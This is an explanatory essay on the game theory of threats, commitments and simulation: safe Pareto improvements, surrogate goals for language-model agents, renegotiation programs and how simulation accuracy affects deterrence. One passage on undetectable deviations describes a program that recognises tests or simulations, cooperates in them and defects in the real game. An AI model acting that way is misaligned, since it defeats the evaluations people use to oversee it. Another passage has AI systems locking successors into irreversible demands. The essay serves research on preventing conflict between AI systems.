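Another proposal is to require a delay before any commitment becomes binding, after which each player can confirm or withdraw it in light of what the others have done. This would prevent some accidental clashes, but a player who is known to withdraw when demands conflict gives others a reason to demand more. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests that each player commit to punish only an opponent who rejects a particular split. That works if both choose the same split, which Kokotajlo's two AI systems fail to do.

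### Making a failed threat less destructive

Players who can't reliably avoid incompatible commitments may still be able to limit the damage. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes that are Pareto improvements however the players would otherwise have played.

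In one example, two countries claim the same desert, which contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army to demand the desert or refrain. If both send armies, they fight a war.

| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country could also leave its army at home and send only its leader. If both did so, the payoffs would match the table, except that a clash of demands would give each country 1 instead of −3. But an unarmed country loses 5 to an armed one, so by default both commissions raise armies.

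The two parliaments can instead tell their commissions to stay unarmed and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. They could enforce this through the commissioners' pay. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so each should demand the desert exactly when it would have done so with an army. The country that would have conceded still concedes, but a clash no longer means war.

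The game in the table has an equilibrium in which each country demands the desert with probability 1/4. They go to war one time in 16 and average 0.75 each, compared with 1 each under the new instructions. The improvement is safe because neither country does worse under the new instructions in any of the four cases, so the parliaments don't need to know these probabilities.

It depends on several conditions. The instructions must be public and binding, and each country's must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could send its army against an unarmed opponent. The commissions must also ignore options that are always worse for them and play games with the same structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses assumptions of this kind to compare games without predicting which equilibrium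 the players will reach. Assuming that games with the same structure are played the same way is reasonable for commissions that look only at their own payoffs, but less so for people who know that a clash is now harmless and find it hard to fear one.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that can be checked afterwards, so the other side doesn't need to inspect a player's instructions beforehand. For example, the players can agree in advance how the result of a token game will decide the real dispute, much as two armies might abide by the result of single combat.

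### Surrogate goals

A target can also make a similar change on its own side by giving its representative a surrogate goal, an extra goal that matters to the representative but not to the target. Tobias Baumann proposed this idea in 2017. Suppose the countess sends a program to deal with the baron and designs it to give protecting a statue that is worthless to her the same priority as protecting her life. The program is then just as likely to give in to a threat against the statue as to a threat against her. If the threat against the statue would be slightly easier for the baron to carry out, he should make that one. He gets the same concession if the program gives in, but if it refuses, he smashes the statue instead of killing her.

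Smashing the statue must harm him nearly as much as carrying out the original punishment, because if it did him no harm, he could make many more threats and larger demands. Nearly all the benefit of the surrogate goal therefore goes to the countess. But it doesn't make him worse off, as a commitment to refuse would, so he has no reason to resist it.

The baron has to believe that the program really cares about the statue. If he suspects that it would let him smash the statue, he will go back to threatening the countess. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to make agents built on language models respond in the same way to both kinds of threat. It favors this over making them less responsive to the original threats, since a threatener might ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence. The Effective Altruism Foundation warns that a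 program that cares about the statue might protect it with a second surrogate goal, and then protect that with a third. Each would have to be slightly easier to threaten than the last, so the countess could end up giving away much more than with only one.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the countries can't estimate how their commissions will play. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider players who have such estimates and ask whether each would still choose a safeguard. The players submit programs that can read each other but can still clash. In one example, two people want to meet but prefer different times. If each expects the other's program to yield to a firm demand, each submits a program that accepts only its player's preferred time, and the two don't meet.

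Their solution is a renegotiation program. It first computes what would happen if both players followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, each player follows their original program. In the meeting example, both could propose a third time that is neither player's favorite but that both like better than not meeting.

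DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, given certain beliefs about the other player, each player does at least as well by agreeing to renegotiate up to a particular point. That point is the lowest payoff the player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the nuclear prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 0, which is what the countess gets by giving in completely. If she and the baron threatened each other, renegotiation could therefore raise each player's payoff from −100 to 0. A more generous fallback could weaken the threat, because if a clash led only to mutual defection, she would get 1 by refusing and 0 by giving in. To make a clash worth exactly 0, they could both defect with probability 100/101 and set off the bomb otherwise. This would cut the chance that a clash sets off the bomb by about 99% without giving her a reason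 to refuse more often.

The result assumes that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent conflict between AI systems, examines this assumption in its 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. An opponent might treat that willingness as a sign of weakness and bargain harder. The group also thinks the algorithm needs changing, because it offers its fallback even to players who take advantage of the offer by demanding more.

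Moral hazard is a related problem. Just as people with insurance may take more risks, players who know that a clash will do little harm may make bigger demands. The agenda distinguishes two ways to rule this out. One requires a player to make the same demands whether or not the opponent accepts the safeguard. The other requires the player to make the demands they would have made if they had known from the start that the opponent would not accept it. A player who always demands 60% of a disputed resource, but would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a safeguard, meets the first requirement and fails the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second is necessary. The second requirement matters most to opponents who never accept the safeguard, since they would otherwise face the higher demand without getting any protection.

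A safe improvement also takes the players' original behaviour as its starting point. If the countess would have given in to the baron, she still gives in, and he still gets 5. Oesterheld has asked why players should adopt the improved version of their original strategies when they could choose different strategies altogether. For instance, the countess might prefer to commit to refusing, if she could do so before the baron made his threat.

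The order of commitments also matters for safeguards such as surrogate goals, which, according to the agenda, arguably work only if a player adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A player that rushes to make a crude, irreversible threat may no longer be able to adopt one. In the agenda's example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. If neither has left its successor a way to renegotiate, they can't avoid the conflict even after both see it coming.

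## How accurate must the simulation be?

Armstrong's baron reads the countess's program and always predicts her correctly. An imperfect model will sometimes miss a deviation and sometimes predict one that the target would not have made. A threat of mutual ruin can still work if the model misses many deviations, but not if it raises more than a very few false alarms.

### Missed deviations and false alarms

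Suppose the baron has adopted nuclear blackmail and acts on his simulation without seeing the countess's move. Let d be the chance that he uses the bomb if she defects, and f the chance that he uses it if she cooperates. Otherwise he defects. If she cooperates, she gets 0 or, with probability f, −100, which averages −100f. If she defects, she averages

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−100) = 1 − 101d.

Cooperating is better for her when

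101d > 1 + 100f.

If there are no false alarms, any d above 1/101 is enough, so the simulation could miss 99 deviations in 100 and still deter her. The misses don't harm the baron, because she doesn't deviate while the threat works.

False alarms, by contrast, happen when the target complies. From a compliant countess the baron averages

5(1 − f) − 100f = 5 − 105f.

As with the risk of refusal, this beats mutual defection only if f is below 4/105, about 3.8%. Even at that limit, he can deter her by catching just over one in 21 of her deviations.

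If the simulation is equally reliable whatever she does, she gives in once it is right more than 101/201 of the time, or about 50.2%. But the baron gains from the threat only if the simulation is right more than 96.2% of the time. Between those figures, she obeys him, but he would have done better not to threaten her.

He can narrow the gap by making his program less likely to punish. With one run of a simulation that is right nine times in ten, he averages 5 − 10.5 = −5.5. If he runs it three times and uses the bomb only when all three runs show a defection, d falls to about 73% and f to 0.1%, and he averages 4.9. This assumes that the runs' errors are independent. If the model is wrong about how the countess thinks, every run will repeat the mistake, so three runs will be no better than one.

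A baron who merely copies what the simulation shows needs much better detection. Even without false alarms, he has to catch more than half of all deviations, as Oesterheld's copying program must against a constant defector. But a false alarm only makes him defect against a cooperator, which gives him a payoff of 5 instead of 3.

These limits depend on the payoff of −100. Armstrong originally used minus infinity, and with that payoff any chance of a false alarm would rule out the threat, just as any chance of refusal did.

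### Leaving the punishment to chance

The baron can also act on fewer false alarms by punishing only some of the defections that his simulation reports. Schelling worked out the arithmetic for such threats in 1960. In his example, the target gets 0 for complying, 1 for defying the threat and going unpunished, and −X for defying it and being punished. Any chance of punishment above 1/(1 + X) deters the target. The countess's payoffs are the same with X = 100, so the threshold is again 1/101.

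Schelling advised the threatener to stay as close to the threshold as possible, because threats go wrong. The threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, the message may not get through, or the target may already have committed to refusing. If the baron always bombs refusers, his threat beats copying only while fewer than 1.9% of targets refuse. Suppose he instead bombs them with a probability just above 1/101. A refusal then brings him about 0 on average, because the small risk of −100 cancels out the 1 he would get from mutual defection. If a share q of targets refuse, the threat earns him about 5(1 − q) per target and copying earns 3 − 2q, so the threat is better as long as fewer than two thirds refuse.

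Randomising also makes a poor simulation usable. Suppose the simulation is right only 60% of the time. If the baron used the bomb whenever the simulation predicted a defection, f would be 40% and he would average −37. If he instead uses it at random after one in 20 of those predictions, d is 3% and f is 2%. The countess still complies, since 101 × 0.03 = 3.03 is just above 1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3, and he averages 2.9.

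Let D be the share of deviations that the simulation reports, and F the share of compliant targets that it reports by mistake. If the baron acts on a fraction π of the reports, he deters the countess when π is above 1/(101D − 100F). At the smallest such fraction, he does better than mutual defection whenever F is less than 0.8D. If the simulation is equally reliable whether she complies or deviates, it meets this condition when it is right more than about 55.6% of the time (5/9). The threshold is 96.2% if he acts on every report.

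Some threats carry a risk of accident from the start. Schelling imagines a driver who, when his hitchhiker pulls a gun, floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Until the car speeds up, the hitchhiker has no reason to believe him, so the driver has to start carrying out the threat before the hitchhiker can comply. He can do this only because some speeds are dangerous enough to frighten the hitchhiker but safe enough for the driver to bear for a short time. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, he would have no usable threat.

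Chance can make a threat more credible, but only if the threatener doesn't control the outcome. Schelling points out that someone who says he may punish admits he is free not to. In what Schelling calls a threat that leaves something to chance, the threatener only partly controls the final decision. His purest example is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong combination comes up. The owner can't stop it, and it keeps running until the enemy complies. Real crises resemble the box because neither side fully controls whether a limited war grows into a general one. Schelling therefore pictures the brink of war as a steepening slope where either side may slip despite its best efforts, rather than a cliff edge from which somebody decides to jump.

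After a refusal, the baron would prefer not to spin such a wheel, because 1 for certain is better than an average of 0. But spinning it lowers his payoff by only about 1 on average, whereas setting off the bomb lowers it by 101. A modest reputation could be worth that much. One later success, worth 4 more than mutual defection, would make up for the spin, while making up for a certain explosion would take 26 successes. If he spins the wheel and nothing happens, his threat is as strong as before. Schelling compares an enemy in this position to someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette and has no reason to think the next round is safer.

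Lowering the risk of punishment makes the baron's threat less harmful for him to carry out, but also less harmful for the countess to defy. With a risk just above 1/101, she gets 0 by yielding and only slightly less by refusing. If her policy is to respond to offers but not to threats, she now loses almost nothing to threateners who ignore that policy, and she still gets 3 from those who take it into account. The baron could raise the risk to 2%, which would give her about −1 for refusing. Refusing would still be her better policy unless about three quarters of threateners would threaten her regardless. When punishment was certain, that figure was 2.9%. Leaving the punishment to chance therefore helps the baron much more against a target who considers only the threat in front of her than against one who chooses a policy for all the threateners she might meet.

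### Players who can partly see each other's plans

Game theorists usually assume that players are opaque, so that if one changes strategy, the others do not react. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2018) instead model players who believe that others may notice a change of strategy and respond to it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* describes this as a setting in which every player simulates the others at no cost, but unreliably.

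In Halpern and Pass's main example, two firms are deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a much larger amount p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so by the usual reasoning both firms sue. But each firm has to discuss the decision with its board, and believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε and make the other firm sue too. If the other firm would otherwise not sue, a firm that sues gains r but loses pε on average, so neither firm sues if pε > r. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

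Here ε corresponds to d, and there are no false alarms. Unlike the baron, the firms don't need to commit to punishing, because suing is profitable anyway. In the prisoner's dilemma without the bomb, the same reasoning supports cooperation if a planned defection would leak more than half the time, as it does for a baron who copies.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, add doubt about what the other player will do. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Suppose the first player believes the other will cooperate with probability β, but would notice a planned defection with probability α and defect in response. Cooperating is then worth βb − c to the first player and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so the first player cooperates if and only if αβb > c (leaving ties aside).

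Capraro and Halpern use this condition to explain why people often cooperate in one-off, anonymous experiments, where nobody can see a change of plan. They suggest that people in the laboratory keep beliefs that suit everyday life, and they cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. They also cite an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. Translucency could explain the difference, since a player whose choice is already known can't react to a change of plan. Capraro and Halpern accept that other motives probably contribute.

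A threat likewise depends on the target's estimate of d, which may be too high. The countess yields to the bomb if she thinks d is above 1/101 and expects no false alarms. People who overestimate how easily others can read them would therefore be easy to threaten, even for someone who could hardly read them.

Halpern and Pass also ask what rational players might do if they could hold any beliefs about how others would react to a change of plan. Their test rules out an action only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other action. In the nuclear prisoner's dilemma it rules out nothing, because every action could lead to −100 and no action's best result is below that. With suitable beliefs, a rational countess could cooperate, defect or use the bomb. Predicting her choice requires knowing what she believes about the baron's response and why. Knowing how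 accurate his simulation is would give her a basis for those beliefs.

### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about games in which players submit programs that receive only partial information about each other. A player has undetectable deviations if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but takes any action she wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria in which each submits a single program are exactly the ordinary game's Nash equilibria without randomisation.

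The nuclear prisoner's dilemma has two such equilibria, mutual defection and mutual destruction. Destruction is an equilibrium because neither player can escape −100 by changing only their own action. The baron can no longer get 5, because the countess could substitute a program that defects and he would not notice. He would respond the same way whether she deviated or not, so d would equal f. She would then comply only if 101d > 1 + 100d, which no probability can satisfy.

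The theorem can apply even if the baron knows a great deal about the countess's program, such as who wrote it, how long it is and how it behaved in a thousand tests. None of this helps him if she could have submitted a program that shared all these features and defected against him.

Duclaux and colleagues give testing as an example. If an opponent sees only how a player's program behaves on certain test inputs, the player can deviate on all other inputs without being detected. Testing can therefore deter her only if her program can't tell the tests from the real game. Likewise, a countess who always recognised a simulation could cooperate in it and defect in reality. If she recognised only some simulations, the baron would catch her in the rest. To defy him safely, she would have to recognise more than 100 out of every 101 simulations, assuming that he never punished by mistake.

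### A target who rolls dice

Even a perfect simulation may not reveal what the target will do if she decides by a random process that the simulator can't predict. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues let the simulator learn the probability of each of the other player's actions, but not which action she will end up taking.

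In a version of the trust game with slightly different numbers, Alice and Bob each get $20,000 if she trusts his robot and it cooperates. If it defects, Bob takes $100,000 from her. She can also walk out, or pay $2,000 to examine the robot first, which reveals how likely it is to cooperate but not what it will actually do. Bob would do better to submit a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than one that always cooperates, because Alice would still trust it after examining it. He can keep lowering the rate until it is just above 100/120, or about 83.3%, where trusting the robot is barely better for her than walking out. But she then earns too little to cover the cost of the examination. The only equilibrium is therefore the one without simulation, in which she walks out and both get nothing. Bob could not exploit her this way in the earlier trust game, where simulation revealed the robot's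 actual choice.

Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before responding and never picks a response when another would be better for both. Simulation can help if Alice also has a safer way to trust Bob, which halves the gains from cooperation but limits her loss to $25,000. If the robot cooperated less than about 88% of the time, she would switch to the safer arrangement, which Bob likes less. So he mostly submits a robot that cooperates at about that rate, and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes examines the robot and otherwise uses the safer arrangement, and both make a profit on average.

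If simulation cannot predict random outcomes, cooperation can be possible where perfect prediction would destroy it. For example, the business partners with the password can cooperate again if the password is randomly generated and simulation reveals that it is random but not what it is.

Alice's problem in the original trust game is that she always makes her best reply, and a 1% risk of defection is not worth walking out over. A threatener who commits to a policy doesn't have this problem. If the baron can read the countess's probabilities, he can respond to any probability q of defection with a q/100 chance of using the bomb. If he otherwise defects, she averages

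(1 − q/100) × q − 100 × q/100 = −q²/100.

Defecting even occasionally therefore leaves her slightly worse off than always cooperating.

If the baron can only run her program once and see one random result, she still can't gain by defecting occasionally, because he would bomb her too often. But his policy is now worse for him, since she may defect in the simulation when she would have cooperated in the real game. Suppose she defects with probability q, independently in the simulation and in the real game. His average payoff is then (1 − q)(5 − 4q) − 100q, which falls below 1 when q is more than about 3.7%. If he knows that q is higher than that, he does better not to threaten her, just as he would with a target who openly refused.

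### Making restraint credible

The countess may expect punishment for complying even if she trusts the simulation, because she may not trust the baron. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance of punishment without one. This is d − f. The condition for the countess to comply can be written in a similar way:

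100(d − f) > 1 − d.

The left side is the extra damage she risks by defecting, and the right side is what she expects to gain by getting away with it. Increasing d and f by the same amount leaves the left side unchanged and barely affects the right.

Seeming more ferocious can therefore fail to strengthen a threat. Myerson warns that too much bluster about being willing to fight makes adversaries wonder whether they would face a fight even if they gave way. They may also expect one concession to bring further demands, and decide that it is better to fight now. A country that relies on deterrence doesn't want its adversaries to believe that appeasing it only encourages further demands, because they are appeasing it when they change their behaviour to avoid its threats.

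According to Myerson, weak countries tend to have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, while powerful countries have more trouble convincing others of their restraint, because powerful countries can fight at less risk to themselves. The baron is like a weak country because the bomb would ruin him too, so the countess has little reason to fear that he would use it on purpose after she had cooperated. A threatener who lost nothing by punishing could easily convince her that he would punish defiance, but she would have less reason to believe that he would spare her if she complied.

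Myerson wants adversaries to be as certain as possible about how a country's response depends on their behaviour. Leaving something to chance can be consistent with this, because the enemy facing Schelling's roulette box knows the odds and how to stop the wheel. Myerson is right that certain punishment has the greatest deterrent value, but the baron needs so little deterrence that he can give up most of that value in exchange for a much smaller risk to himself.

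A reputation for restraint also depends on others being able to tell whether the threatener has kept his word. Myerson thinks independent observers are usually the best judges, because adversaries won't give their honest opinions in public. Judging is harder when the threatener punishes what a simulation shows, because observers can see whether a country has crossed a border but may have no way to check what a private model predicted. If the baron bombed a countess who had cooperated, observers couldn't tell an honest false alarm from a broken promise unless they could run the simulation themselves.

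*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not trample them if AI gave it the military power to do so. It could send costly signals, which reveal its intentions or change its incentives, or it could make such an attack difficult or impossible. A baron who destroyed his bomb would prove his restraint, but he could no longer threaten anyone with it. To keep the threat, he would have to give up only the ability to use the bomb on someone who had complied, for example by giving control of it to a third party who could check the simulation.
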